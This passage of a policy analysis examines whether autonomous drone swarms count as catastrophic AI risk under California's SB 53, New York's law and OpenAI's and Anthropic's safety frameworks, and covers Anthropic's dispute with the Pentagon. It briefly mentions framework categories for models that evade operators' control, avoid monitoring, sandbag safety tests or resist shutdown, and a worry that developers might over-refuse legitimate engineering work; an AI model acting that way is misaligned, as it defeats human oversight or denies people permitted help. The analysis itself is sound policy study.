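| A user gets coding help from a frontier model for a swarm | Probably not | "Expert-level assistance" counts only for CBRN weapons |
| A frontier model directs the swarm unsupervised | Yes | "No meaningful human oversight"; "murder" |
| A small vision model on each drone chooses the targets | No | "Frontier model" |
| The swarm carries a chemical agent | Yes, if a frontier model gave expert-level help with the agent or its release | "Creation or release" of a chemical weapon |
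| A federal force uses the swarm lawfully | No | "Lawful activity of the federal government" |
| A foreign army uses the swarm in war | Only if the killing would be a listed crime, such as murder | "Murder"; the exclusion covers only the federal government |
| Each attack in a series kills 20 people | Usually not | "A single incident"; "more than 50 people" |

Coding help is a doubtful case because California's criminal law treats a person who knowingly helps a murderer as guilty of murder. A lawyer could therefore argue that the model's help "would constitute" murder if a human had given it. But a human helper would have to know about the planned killing and mean to assist it, and a user can hide the purpose by asking for ordinary flight software. The user who tests the code and launches the drones also seems to provide the human intervention that takes a case off the list. The point about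 intervention would be weaker if a model wrote the whole program over several hours with nobody watching. Even then, the lawyer's argument would make the separate clause on CBRN weapons almost redundant, because nearly all knowing help with a deadly attack would already count as murder.

The better reading of meaningful human intervention is that oversight has to continue during the attack. A developer might argue that a terrorist who orders a frontier model to kill everyone in a square with a drone swarm has intervened meaningfully, because a human made the decision. But if the initial order were enough, the clause would cover little except models that kill on their own initiative, and the clause on evading control already covers most of those.

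The definition is harder to apply when a person approves each target. If the approval is real, the attack falls outside the definition, even if the model does everything else and the death toll is the same. But an operator who confirms hundreds of targets without time to look at them is arguably not providing "meaningful" oversight. The developer could also argue that the risk of such an attack was too remote to be material. The strength of that argument would depend on what the model could do and who had access to it.

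*A small model on each drone.* *Slaughterbots* shows this attack, which most clearly fails to meet the definition of the seven. Software that only recognises people or vehicles is not designed for general output, and developers can train it with a tiny fraction of 10^26 operations. The number of drones makes no difference, because the threshold applies to training a model, not to how many copies are in use.

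The result might change if the small model was trained to imitate a frontier model, a common method called knowledge distillation. New York's original law covered some distilled models, but the amendment removed that provision, as Cooley notes, and California's text has no equivalent. The distilled model would therefore be outside the definition, though a developer that supplied the large model might still have contributed to the harm. Whether that contribution was listed conduct would raise the same problem as coding help.

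SB 53 treats small models differently in its chapter on whistleblowers, which defines catastrophic risk in terms of a "foundation model" with no minimum amount of computing. The chapter could therefore protect an employee of a frontier developer who warns about a smaller general-purpose model. It would not cover warnings about an ordinary target-recognition program, or employees of a drone maker that had never trained a frontier model.

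A drone attack with a chemical weapon can meet the definition only if the attackers used a frontier model. If the model helped only with the drones' flight software, the outcome depends on whether that was expert-level assistance in the weapon's "release", which seems likely if the purpose of the flight was to spread the agent. The same software would probably not count if the drones carried explosives. A chemical attack that injured 51 people could therefore be a catastrophic risk even though a bombing that killed 5,000 was not. The developer could still rely on the exclusion for public information if the attackers could have found substantially the same help elsewhere.

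SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, but it does not specify whether an attack by a federal force must comply only with American law or also with the law of war as other countries understand it. If the force deliberately killed civilians, the exclusion would not apply, and the attack could count as murder by an unsupervised model. The exclusion also might not apply if a model evaded its operators' control during an otherwise lawful mission, because the escape is hard to describe as the government's activity. Separately, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

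Soldiers in a foreign army who kill enemy soldiers in accordance with the law of war do not commit murder, so a model that did the same would not meet the definition, but one that hunted civilians would. A mistake such as the Nigerian army's at Tudun Biri would meet it only if the error was bad enough to show a conscious disregard for life. In most actual wars the question would not arise, because a person still chooses the target.

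It is also unclear how far California's law, SB 53, applies abroad. The definition does not depend on where the victims are, and a Californian company would have its duties in California. SB 53 has no express territorial limit, but Cooley points out that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. The law might therefore not cover a foreign company that trained a model for its own country's army. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

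A series of three attacks that killed 20 people each would cause 60 deaths in total. A court could well treat the attacks as one incident if a single order sent drones to three parts of a city at the same time, but it would be much less likely to if they came weeks apart. Serious injuries could also bring a single attack over the casualty threshold, as they may have in the strike on Nizhnekamsk. If the model had escaped its developer's control, the developer would have to report the first death.

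## The thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

Several AI companies wrote their own rules for catastrophic risk before any state passed a law on it. In a safety framework, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will look for in its models, sets levels of each ability, and promises safeguards for models that reach those levels. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for such abilities, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a framework, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon.

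OpenAI's main framework sets a much higher casualty figure than the state laws do, and Anthropic's current one sets none. Neither framework has a category for conventional weapons, so a swarm armed with explosives falls mostly outside both, no matter how many people it kills.

### Levels of ability, not numbers of deaths

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI describes how the capability could lead to severe harm (a threat model) and sets two thresholds, High and Critical.

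In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and strong security against theft. A model reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI promises to halt further development of such a model until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

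For both thresholds, testers measure what a model can do and do not estimate deaths. OpenAI uses the casualty figure earlier, when it decides which abilities should have a category. An ability without a category has no thresholds, so no test result for it would trigger safeguards.

These thresholds leave a lot to judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of developers' frameworks, found that OpenAI's thresholds were mostly qualitative and not clearly linked to specific tests. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

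A company can change its own safety framework whenever it likes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Companies can't change the threshold in California's statute, which the legislature set at more than 50 casualties, and the attorney general can sue a large developer that neglects its duties under the law.

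In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of an assessment Anthropic published in August 2026, the AI blogger Zvi says he no longer takes such documents literally. He would expect the company to change or work around a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and to act as if a threshold had been crossed if a model was obviously dangerous but had not technically crossed one. On this view, leaving drones out of a framework matters less than leaving them out of a law. A developer could respond to a clear danger from drones without having a category for them, but its framework would not oblige it to look for that danger.

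### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Taken literally, that means at least 2,000 people, about 40 times the threshold in the state laws, or at least $200 billion, 200 times their threshold for damage. OpenAI deliberately set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it addresses many smaller harms by other means. Unlike the state laws, OpenAI's definition does not require the harm to come from a single incident.

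OpenAI makes an ability a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which are based partly on Meta's framework. The last column of the table applies these criteria to a frontier model's help with an armed autonomous swarm. The verdicts in that column are interpretations and do not come from OpenAI.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Help with an autonomous swarm |
|---|---|---|
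| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Passes |
| Measurable | Tests of abilities that closely track the potential for the harm | Disputed |
| Severe | A plausible threat model that would create severe harm | Passes for a state, doubtful for a small cell |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could achieve at that scale, with those attackers or at that cost, using existing tools without frontier AI | Fails for a state, disputed for armed groups |
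| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that no feasible measure could remedy | Passes for one attack, doubtful for a campaign |

*Plausible.* OpenAI only asks whether someone can identify a path to the harm. An armed group with drones but no software for finding people could ask a frontier model to write some. Kallenborn called creating a swarm fundamentally a programming problem, and frontier models are very good at programming. Scharre's objections make this path less likely, since a model cannot supply a factory or keep a large plot secret, but they don't rule it out.

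*Measurable.* Developers already test how well their models write software, and they could include software for simulated drones. But the tests must closely track the potential for severe harm. A high score would be weak evidence that anyone could kill thousands of people, because that also depends on the supply of drones, the defences and the attacker's ability to stay hidden. Biology has a similar gap, since a terrorist needs a laboratory as well as advice, but OpenAI tracks biology anyway. The gap is probably wider for drones because much of the skill involved is ordinary programming, so a test might not distinguish a dangerous model from one that is merely good at writing code.

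*Severe.* The highest toll reported for a single drone attack is the 226 deaths claimed at Amiet market, of which the UN had confirmed only 30. However, OpenAI asks for a plausible threat model, not a precedent. If defences stop 90 percent of drones and each one that gets through kills one person, killing 2,000 people would take 20,000 drones. That is fewer than Ukraine makes in a day by its president's figure, although few of those could find people by themselves. A state could meet this criterion, but a small cell would have great difficulty buying and hiding so many drones.

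Deaths over a long campaign could also qualify, because the definition doesn't require them to occur in a single incident. The UN attributed more than 1,630 civilian deaths in Sudan to drones in the first ten months of 2026. With grave injuries included, the total may well be in the thousands.

The "net new" criterion is the hardest for a swarm to meet. Any state with artillery or bombers could have killed thousands of people in 2021, so a state's swarm would not produce a new outcome. Small groups had also killed thousands before then, as the 19 hijackers did in September 2001. OpenAI could describe the outcome more narrowly, as a few people killing thousands with drones that find their own victims. Nobody could have done that in 2021, but it would also have to be out of reach without frontier AI. The software that recognises targets on drones in Ukraine is small and specialised, and human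 engineers can write more of it.

Choussat, one of the writers most worried about drones, titled his forum post *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*. If he is right, an attacker would not need a frontier model, so the risk is not net new and OpenAI has a good reason not to track it.

The best reply relies on OpenAI's words about the attacker and the cost. An outcome can be new because AI lets people achieve it who could not before, even if a government could. A group that could not hire a team of roboticists might get the same work from a model. This would matter only if the group already had the drones, the crews and somewhere safe to work, and lacked mainly the software. Few independent cells would fit that description, but some state-backed groups may, particularly if a sponsor gives them aircraft and withholds its best code.

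A single large drone attack easily meets the criterion that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", because the people hit are harmed at once. A campaign is a less clear case, because defenders have time to adapt, as Ukraine did to Russia's jet drones. Under OpenAI's definition, deaths can add up over months, but that makes the harm harder to describe as immediate or beyond remedy.

### Abilities that OpenAI studies but does not track

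A swarm would be a better fit for OpenAI's second list, the "Research Categories", which covers abilities that do not meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and better tests for them. The list has five entries:

- carrying out a long attack without human direction
- deliberately performing differently in safety tests
- surviving and replicating without human help
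- undermining safeguards
- helping to create nuclear or radiological threats

Nuclear weapons are on this list, not among the Tracked Categories, even though they are the most destructive weapons in existence, so a weapon's deadliness does not alone determine its category. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that much of the necessary knowledge is secret and fissile material is hard to get, so nobody can fully study the risk outside classified settings. Neither protection applies to drones, because shops sell them and much of the software is public.

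The entry on survival and replication comes closest to covering a model that runs a swarm by itself. It includes illegal acts that together cause severe harm, whether the model commits them on instruction or on its own initiative. But the model must also be able to replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, so a model that could direct a massacre on someone's orders but lacked those abilities would not meet the description.

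### How OpenAI adopted the state figure

OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It kept the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach to the most serious risks, and acknowledges that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

OpenAI's newer document also uses the term "severe harm", but there it includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. An attack that killed 60 people with a model's material contribution would therefore be severe harm under the newer document but fall far below the threshold in the older one.

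The newer definition also mentions only "fatalities", while the state laws count serious injuries as well. A drone attack that killed 40 people and seriously injured 30 would exceed California's threshold but not the figure OpenAI gives. OpenAI is probably using "fatalities" as shorthand, since it states elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them.

OpenAI lowered its casualty threshold from thousands of deaths to 50, but this has had almost no effect on what testers look for. The newer framework replaces High and Critical with numbered tiers. In biology and chemistry, Tier 2 repeats the old High threshold almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. A model that could not help a novice make a known weapon in 2025 therefore does not move into Tier 2 just because the casualty figure is lower.

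The categories changed more. The newer framework covers cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes "autonomous conduct" that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This wording comes from SB 53 and covers one kind of drone attack, in which a frontier model directs a swarm to kill civilians without human supervision.

An attack that a model carries out on a terrorist's orders fits awkwardly under "loss of control", which OpenAI describes as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The terrorist has not lost control of the model if it obeys his order to attack a crowd. SB 53 avoids this problem by listing unsupervised killing and escape from control separately.

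The tiers for loss of control would also reveal little about such a model. They describe how complex a task the model can complete alone, and how well it can deceive its testers or avoid monitoring. None describes the ability to operate vehicles or weapons. A model able to run a swarm for hours might reach a high tier because of its general autonomy, and OpenAI might then restrict it, but an obedient model with ordinary skills and access to drones could stay in a low one. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for the parts about self-improvement.

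### Anthropic's disappearing number

Anthropic used to have a figure very close to OpenAI's. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The definition covered only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model.

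That policy also left the means of attack fairly open. It required stronger safeguards for a model if access to it would substantially increase the risk of deliberate catastrophe by spreading capabilities, lowering costs or enabling new methods of attack. Anthropic gave CBRN and cyber threats as examples and planned to begin with biology, but the wording did not exclude other weapons. The 2023 text could have applied to a model that made it much easier to kill thousands of people with drones.

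The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and contains no casualty figure. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning, for the most severe potential harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic expressly declines to adopt any statutory definition and deals with SB 53 in a separate document.

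In place of a general test of misuse, the policy has four thresholds:

- significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons
- the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop new ones
- AI systems with enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely
- automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security

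Anthropic specifies a scale of harm only for new chemical and biological weapons, which must be able to cause consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. COVID-19 has caused more than seven million reported deaths, at least 70 times Kallenborn's worst case for a swarm. In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described a higher threshold, damage "far beyond" COVID-19, which Anthropic revised in May. Zvi points out that the new wording also narrowed the threshold to whether a model can substitute for rare experts, leaving out other ways a model might help.

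The policy gives four examples of fields where automated research could upset the balance of power: "weapons development", energy, robotics and AI itself. It does not mention drones, conventional weapons or autonomous weapons, but a model that could do the work of a large, top-tier team of weapons researchers could presumably design better swarms. Robotics research is also relevant to swarms.

For now, Anthropic tests only for the automation of AI research. It considers models likely to be strongest in this field and their ability there easier to assess, and it expects faster AI research to bring the other dangers closer too. The threshold also concerns research on the scale of a national programme, so a model that helped a militia adapt existing software would fall far below it.

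### How Anthropic chooses its threats

The *Risk Report* is one of a series in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models every three to six months. An appendix to the February edition explains how the company prioritizes threats. Anthropic looks for threats that are both very damaging and highly likely, and where AI clearly adds to the danger that other technologies already create. It gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change that. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would develop without early warning.

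These considerations overlap with OpenAI's five criteria, but Anthropic weighs them together, so a threat does not have to meet every one. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of expected damage by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size. To use invented numbers, suppose a pandemic weapon had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing seven million people and a swarm attack had a 1 in 10 chance of killing 3,000. The pandemic weapon would rank higher, with 7,000 expected deaths compared with 300, even though the swarm attack is a hundred times as likely.

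History gives less support to Anthropic's own choices. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack killed 14 people, while single drone strikes have killed several times as many, so a ranking by past damage would put drones above chemical terrorism. Anthropic keeps chemical and biological weapons on its list because it expects AI to give far more people the expertise these weapons require. An argument for adding drones would also have to rest on what AI is expected to change. The scaling argument does, because it predicts that with autonomous drones the number of deaths will no longer depend on the number of attackers.

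One reason not to prioritize drone swarms is that a plot with thousands of drones is hard to hide, whereas a biological attack may go unnoticed until people fall ill.

Anthropic published the next edition on 14 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new edition raised the estimated risk from misaligned models from very low to low, but covered the same subjects: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Zvi thought it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main threats. He also worried that a company that picks out three threats will end up neglecting the rest, which is how drones could be missed.

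Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on customers it had caught and blocked, lists "conventional weapons development" among seven areas of misuse. Anthropic therefore tries to detect and stop such work, but does not treat the ability to help with it as one that changes which safeguards a new model needs.

The same report also describes a Russian espionage group that used AI at every stage of a hacking campaign against Ukrainian and European targets. The group stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system functioned. Such theft could let attackers get military-grade software without writing it. In OpenAI's framework, a model's contribution would belong under cybersecurity, where the Critical threshold already refers to the hacking of military systems. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has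 no cyber threshold.

Anthropic covers cyber offence in its separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework also covers CBRN threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic describes it as the framework for its legal duties, while describing the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. OpenAI separates its two documents similarly.

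### The frameworks compared

The table compares the main OpenAI and Anthropic texts.

| Framework | Scale of harm | What it tracks | Conventional or autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Not in the Tracked or Research Categories |
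| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, from a single incident | CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | No category, but loss of control includes autonomous killing |
| Anthropic, first policy, 2023 | Thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, as examples | Misuse in general, autonomy and replication | Not among the examples of misuse |
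| Anthropic, version 3.4, 2026 | No figure | Known and new chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | "Weapons development" only as a field of research |

Other developers focus on much the same dangers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has qualitative thresholds for help with CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, an exploratory one for harmful manipulation, and two for accelerating AI research. Meta's 2025 framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Microsoft's covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and Amazon's covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. xAI divided its framework between malicious use and loss of control.

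### Sixty deaths and three thousand

Suppose attackers use a frontier model to write some of the software for a drone swarm, which then kills 60 people in a crowd with conventional explosives. This would be well short of severe harm under the *Preparedness Framework*. The death toll exceeds the figure in OpenAI's newer framework, but none of that framework's four categories covers help with software for a conventional weapon. The attack would not be catastrophic under Anthropic's current policy, in the plain meaning the company gives the word.

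The result changes if the model directed the drones itself without supervision, because the killing would be autonomous conduct that amounts to murder, which OpenAI's newer framework includes under loss of control. Anthropic's voluntary policy would still not cover the killing unless the model was also engaged in the kind of sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely. Anthropic would have to address the risk under SB 53 instead.

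If the swarm kills 3,000 people, the harm is severe by OpenAI's original definition, but the company still has no Tracked Category for it. A model could be excellent at writing swarm software without reaching High or Critical in any category, and the framework would require no safeguards against that use. The result under OpenAI's newer framework is the same as for 60 deaths, because 60 deaths already exceeded its threshold and the categories have not changed.

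For Anthropic, the question is whether the larger attack would destabilise global systems. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed a similar number of people and led to a long war in Afghanistan, so killing on this scale can have consequences far beyond the victims. A comparable drone attack would arguably be catastrophic in the ordinary sense of the word, but a model that had only helped with the software would still not have crossed any of the four thresholds. Under the 2023 policy, the same attack would have matched Anthropic's example of a catastrophe if a model had directly caused it and it would not have happened otherwise.

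If a model had helped novices make a chemical agent that the drones carried, the model would have reached OpenAI's High threshold before the attack. OpenAI's framework would have required the safeguards whether the agent later killed 60 people, 3,000 or nobody.

Either attack with explosives could still lead the companies to change their frameworks. OpenAI reviews its Tracked Categories periodically, or when it learns significant new information. Anthropic gives such attacks a low priority partly because they are unprecedented, and that reason would no longer hold. Both companies could then add a category, but its thresholds would apply only to models they assessed later.

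## Whether autonomous weapons belong in definitions of catastrophic AI risk

Legislatures and developers could widen their lists without waiting for such an attack. The argument for doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Attacks that kill the same number of people deserve the same attention, whatever the weapon.
2. The present lists leave out help with conventional weapons, including autonomous ones.
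3. A frontier model could contribute materially to a mass killing with such weapons.
4. So the lists should include them.

Premise 2 describes the texts accurately, although the state laws and OpenAI's newer framework cover a frontier model that kills people without supervision. The other two premises are more doubtful, and even if they are true, adding autonomous weapons to the list might do little good.

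### Equal deaths

The state laws seem to be based on premise 1, since they apply the same casualty threshold to every cause they list. But nobody suggests that AI laws should cover lorries, although a lorry attack in Nice killed 86 people. A legislature also has to consider how much worse an attack could have been.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that biology is the area that worries him most. He points out that some biological agents could kill millions of people and spread by themselves, while defenders have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for whole populations. A biological attack with 51 victims is therefore a warning of something far larger, while a drone attack with the same number of victims may not be, because it ends when the drones run out.

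This justifies listing biology, but not the rest of the list. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin killed 14 people, and Kallenborn thinks radiological weapons do not easily cause mass casualties. Amodei himself considers cyberattacks much less likely to kill people than biological attacks. The state laws list all of these, so the size of the worst case cannot be the reason they leave out drones.

### Scarce knowledge

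A better explanation for the CBRN list is that AI supplies the knowledge that most people who want such weapons lack. Amodei argues that the ability to kill on a large scale and the wish to do it rarely occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while a "disturbed loner" who wants to kill strangers has no such training. A capable model could give the loner the skill. Anthropic's measurements provide some evidence for this. By mid-2025, they suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons.

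Amodei extends the concern to any field where great destruction requires a high level of skill and discipline. A drone swarm also requires skill, but a model cannot supply the aircraft, the explosives or the people to launch them. Choussat's view that such drones need no new technology also counts against premise 3, because a model hardly makes a material contribution if attackers can do without it.

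The CBRN list does not consistently fit this logic, though, because it includes nuclear weapons, and the main obstacle to building one is fissile material. Choussat also gives frontier AI a larger role than the title of his forum post implies. He expects the first fully autonomous drones to come from the United States and China, because both have precision manufacturing and frontier models that can help with military research. Amodei similarly expects research by powerful AI to make one country's drones far superior to another's and to speed up their manufacture.

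Premise 3 is therefore strongest for governments, weaker for state-backed groups that have aircraft but lack good software, and weakest for independent cells.

Amodei's essay contains another argument for inclusion, though he does not apply it to drones. He thinks the best objection to his fears about biological attacks is that few violent people may want to use biological weapons, because germs can infect the attacker, are hard to aim at particular people, and do not suit the military fantasies that many killers have. None of these drawbacks would put anyone off drones. Developers could also measure how much a model helps by comparing people who write software for simulated swarms with and without it.

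### Existing law and civilian software

Other laws may already fill the gap that premise 2 describes. In the United States, anyone who buys explosives needs a federal licence or permit, and arms export rules restrict foreigners' access to weapons and to technical data about them. Philippi, the Nashville plotter, was caught partly because he had to order his explosives from strangers.

But the legislatures listed chemical weapons, biological weapons and murder even though federal law already bans the first two and murder is a crime everywhere. Those laws deal with the attacker or the supplier, while SB 53 requires the developer to consider in advance what its model might contribute to an attack, which no explosives licence does. Export rules generally don't cover information that is already public, and they do nothing about a domestic customer who asks for ordinary flight software.

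A more serious difficulty is that most people who use software that helps drones navigate or find people are innocent, such as surveyors, film crews and rescue teams. Choussat thinks this is partly why states have largely failed to restrict drones. Other weapons of mass destruction have few uses except terror and leverage, while drones have so many that he sees no clear point at which to intervene. A developer under pressure to prevent swarms might start refusing to help engineers who have nothing to do with weapons.

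Developers already accept some of this burden in other fields. Anthropic runs classifiers that detect and block output related to biological weapons, and Amodei writes that they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. Anthropic also lets users apply through a verification programme for wider access to do security work that its safeguards would otherwise block. However, the biological classifiers look for long conversations about obscure steps that few legitimate users need. Most swarm software has no such distinguishing steps, so a filter would either miss many harmful requests or block many legitimate ones. The objection therefore counts heavily against filters but much less against a duty to assess the risk, since SB 53 does not require a company to refuse any request.

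### Governments and priorities

Governments are the most likely users of large swarms, and a US state's AI law can do little to constrain them. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity, and California could not regulate the US military in any case. A foreign army can use its own models. Choussat thinks rogue states have the most to gain, because autonomous drones add little to the power of countries that already have nuclear weapons.

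A wider list would still affect the developer. A foreign force might steal a Californian company's model or rent it through an intermediary, and the company would have to plan for both. The federal exclusion would not protect a company whose model helped a government agency kill people unlawfully. But no change to the list would restrain a government that builds both the model and the drones.

The last objection is that a longer list would distract developers from the worst risks. Amodei warns that overly prescriptive laws can lead to "safety theater", tests that waste time without making anyone safer. He says Anthropic has often found its own voluntary rules too rigid. He would start with transparency and write narrower laws as evidence of particular dangers appears. He is defending an approach that he says Anthropic supported and helped write into law, through SB 53 and New York's RAISE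 Act.

The worry about distraction is reasonable for OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which reserves its main categories for harm to thousands of people. It is much less reasonable for the state laws, because a legislature that sets its threshold at just over 50 casualties has already chosen to cover more than the worst risks.

### Amodei's drone army

Developers discuss autonomous weapons openly outside their frameworks. In his essay, Amodei treats armed swarms as a means of seizing power, and he thinks the misuse of AI to seize power probably deserves substantially more worry than destruction by individuals and small groups. He imagines "millions or billions" of armed drones, with powerful AI controlling them locally and an even more powerful AI coordinating them across the world. Such a force could defeat any army and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen.

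He worries less about the number of deaths than about there being too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In March he described the danger as a single leader with ten million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). Aguirre had made a similar point about weapons that cannot disobey.

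Amodei asks for great caution and guardrails on autonomous weapons, and perhaps for oversight by branches of government other than the executive, but he does not want a ban. He writes that drones have been key to defending Ukraine and would probably be key to defending Taiwan, so he finds autonomous weapons a harder case than mass surveillance of a country's own citizens. He suggests that a swarm attack might rank between a conventional attack and a nuclear one, and he is unsure whether a country would use nuclear weapons to stop a swarm that was about to conquer it.

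Amodei and Choussat disagree about who would benefit from autonomous weapons. Amodei worries most about China's government, then about democracies with advanced AI, while Choussat expects swarms to matter more to weaker states than to great powers. They have different weapons in mind. Choussat describes cheap drones that could exist within years, while Amodei describes a vast force commanded by AI far more capable than any that existed when he wrote.

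### The dispute with the Pentagon

A month later Anthropic had to decide what it would let the US military do. *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (Press Rundown, 2026) reports that the company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which follows the court's account, reports that Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department, now also called the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that language.

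Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that frontier AI was not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons and that the guardrails such weapons needed did not exist. He added that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research to make them more reliable. He was therefore objecting to using the weapons now, without oversight, rather than to the weapons themselves. Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on either restriction (Fortune, 2026).

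On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Anthropic's Claude models in Pentagon systems a significant supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered their removal within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

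Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The case concerns the government's procurement powers, so neither outcome would establish whether autonomous weapons are safe.

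OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the day after Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the company's red lines, one of which is that nobody may use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract is narrower and rules out independent direction of such weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every attack, so the contract may allow some of what the red line forbids.

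OpenAI is nevertheless confident that its models cannot power autonomous weapons under the agreement. The models run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. It also maintains that the contract holds the Pentagon to today's rules even if those rules change. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) concluded in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that this last claim appears to be wrong, based on the contract's published wording and a long line of Supreme Court decisions.

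The argument about the cloud also addresses only part of what Amodei describes. A drone that has lost its radio link needs its own software to find a target, but the more powerful AI that coordinates his imagined army could run in a data centre and send orders to drones that carry much smaller models.

### Swarm contests and usage rules

TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* describes a six-month Pentagon competition with a $100 million reward for autonomous drone swarms that obey spoken commands. Elon Musk's companies SpaceX and xAI joined it, although Musk had signed a 2017 open letter warning the UN about autonomous weapons.

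OpenAI took part in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest through two of the selected defence companies. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), its technology would only turn commanders' speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or choose targets. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that Google's entry was also selected, but that the company withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review.

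Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was negotiating over its red lines, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). This does not clearly contradict its position, because a swarm that takes spoken orders has a person in charge, and Anthropic had offered to do research with the Pentagon. But a spoken order can be as broad as the one reportedly given to the ten drones near Bakhmut. Whether such a swarm is fully autonomous depends on how much the commander leaves the drones to decide.

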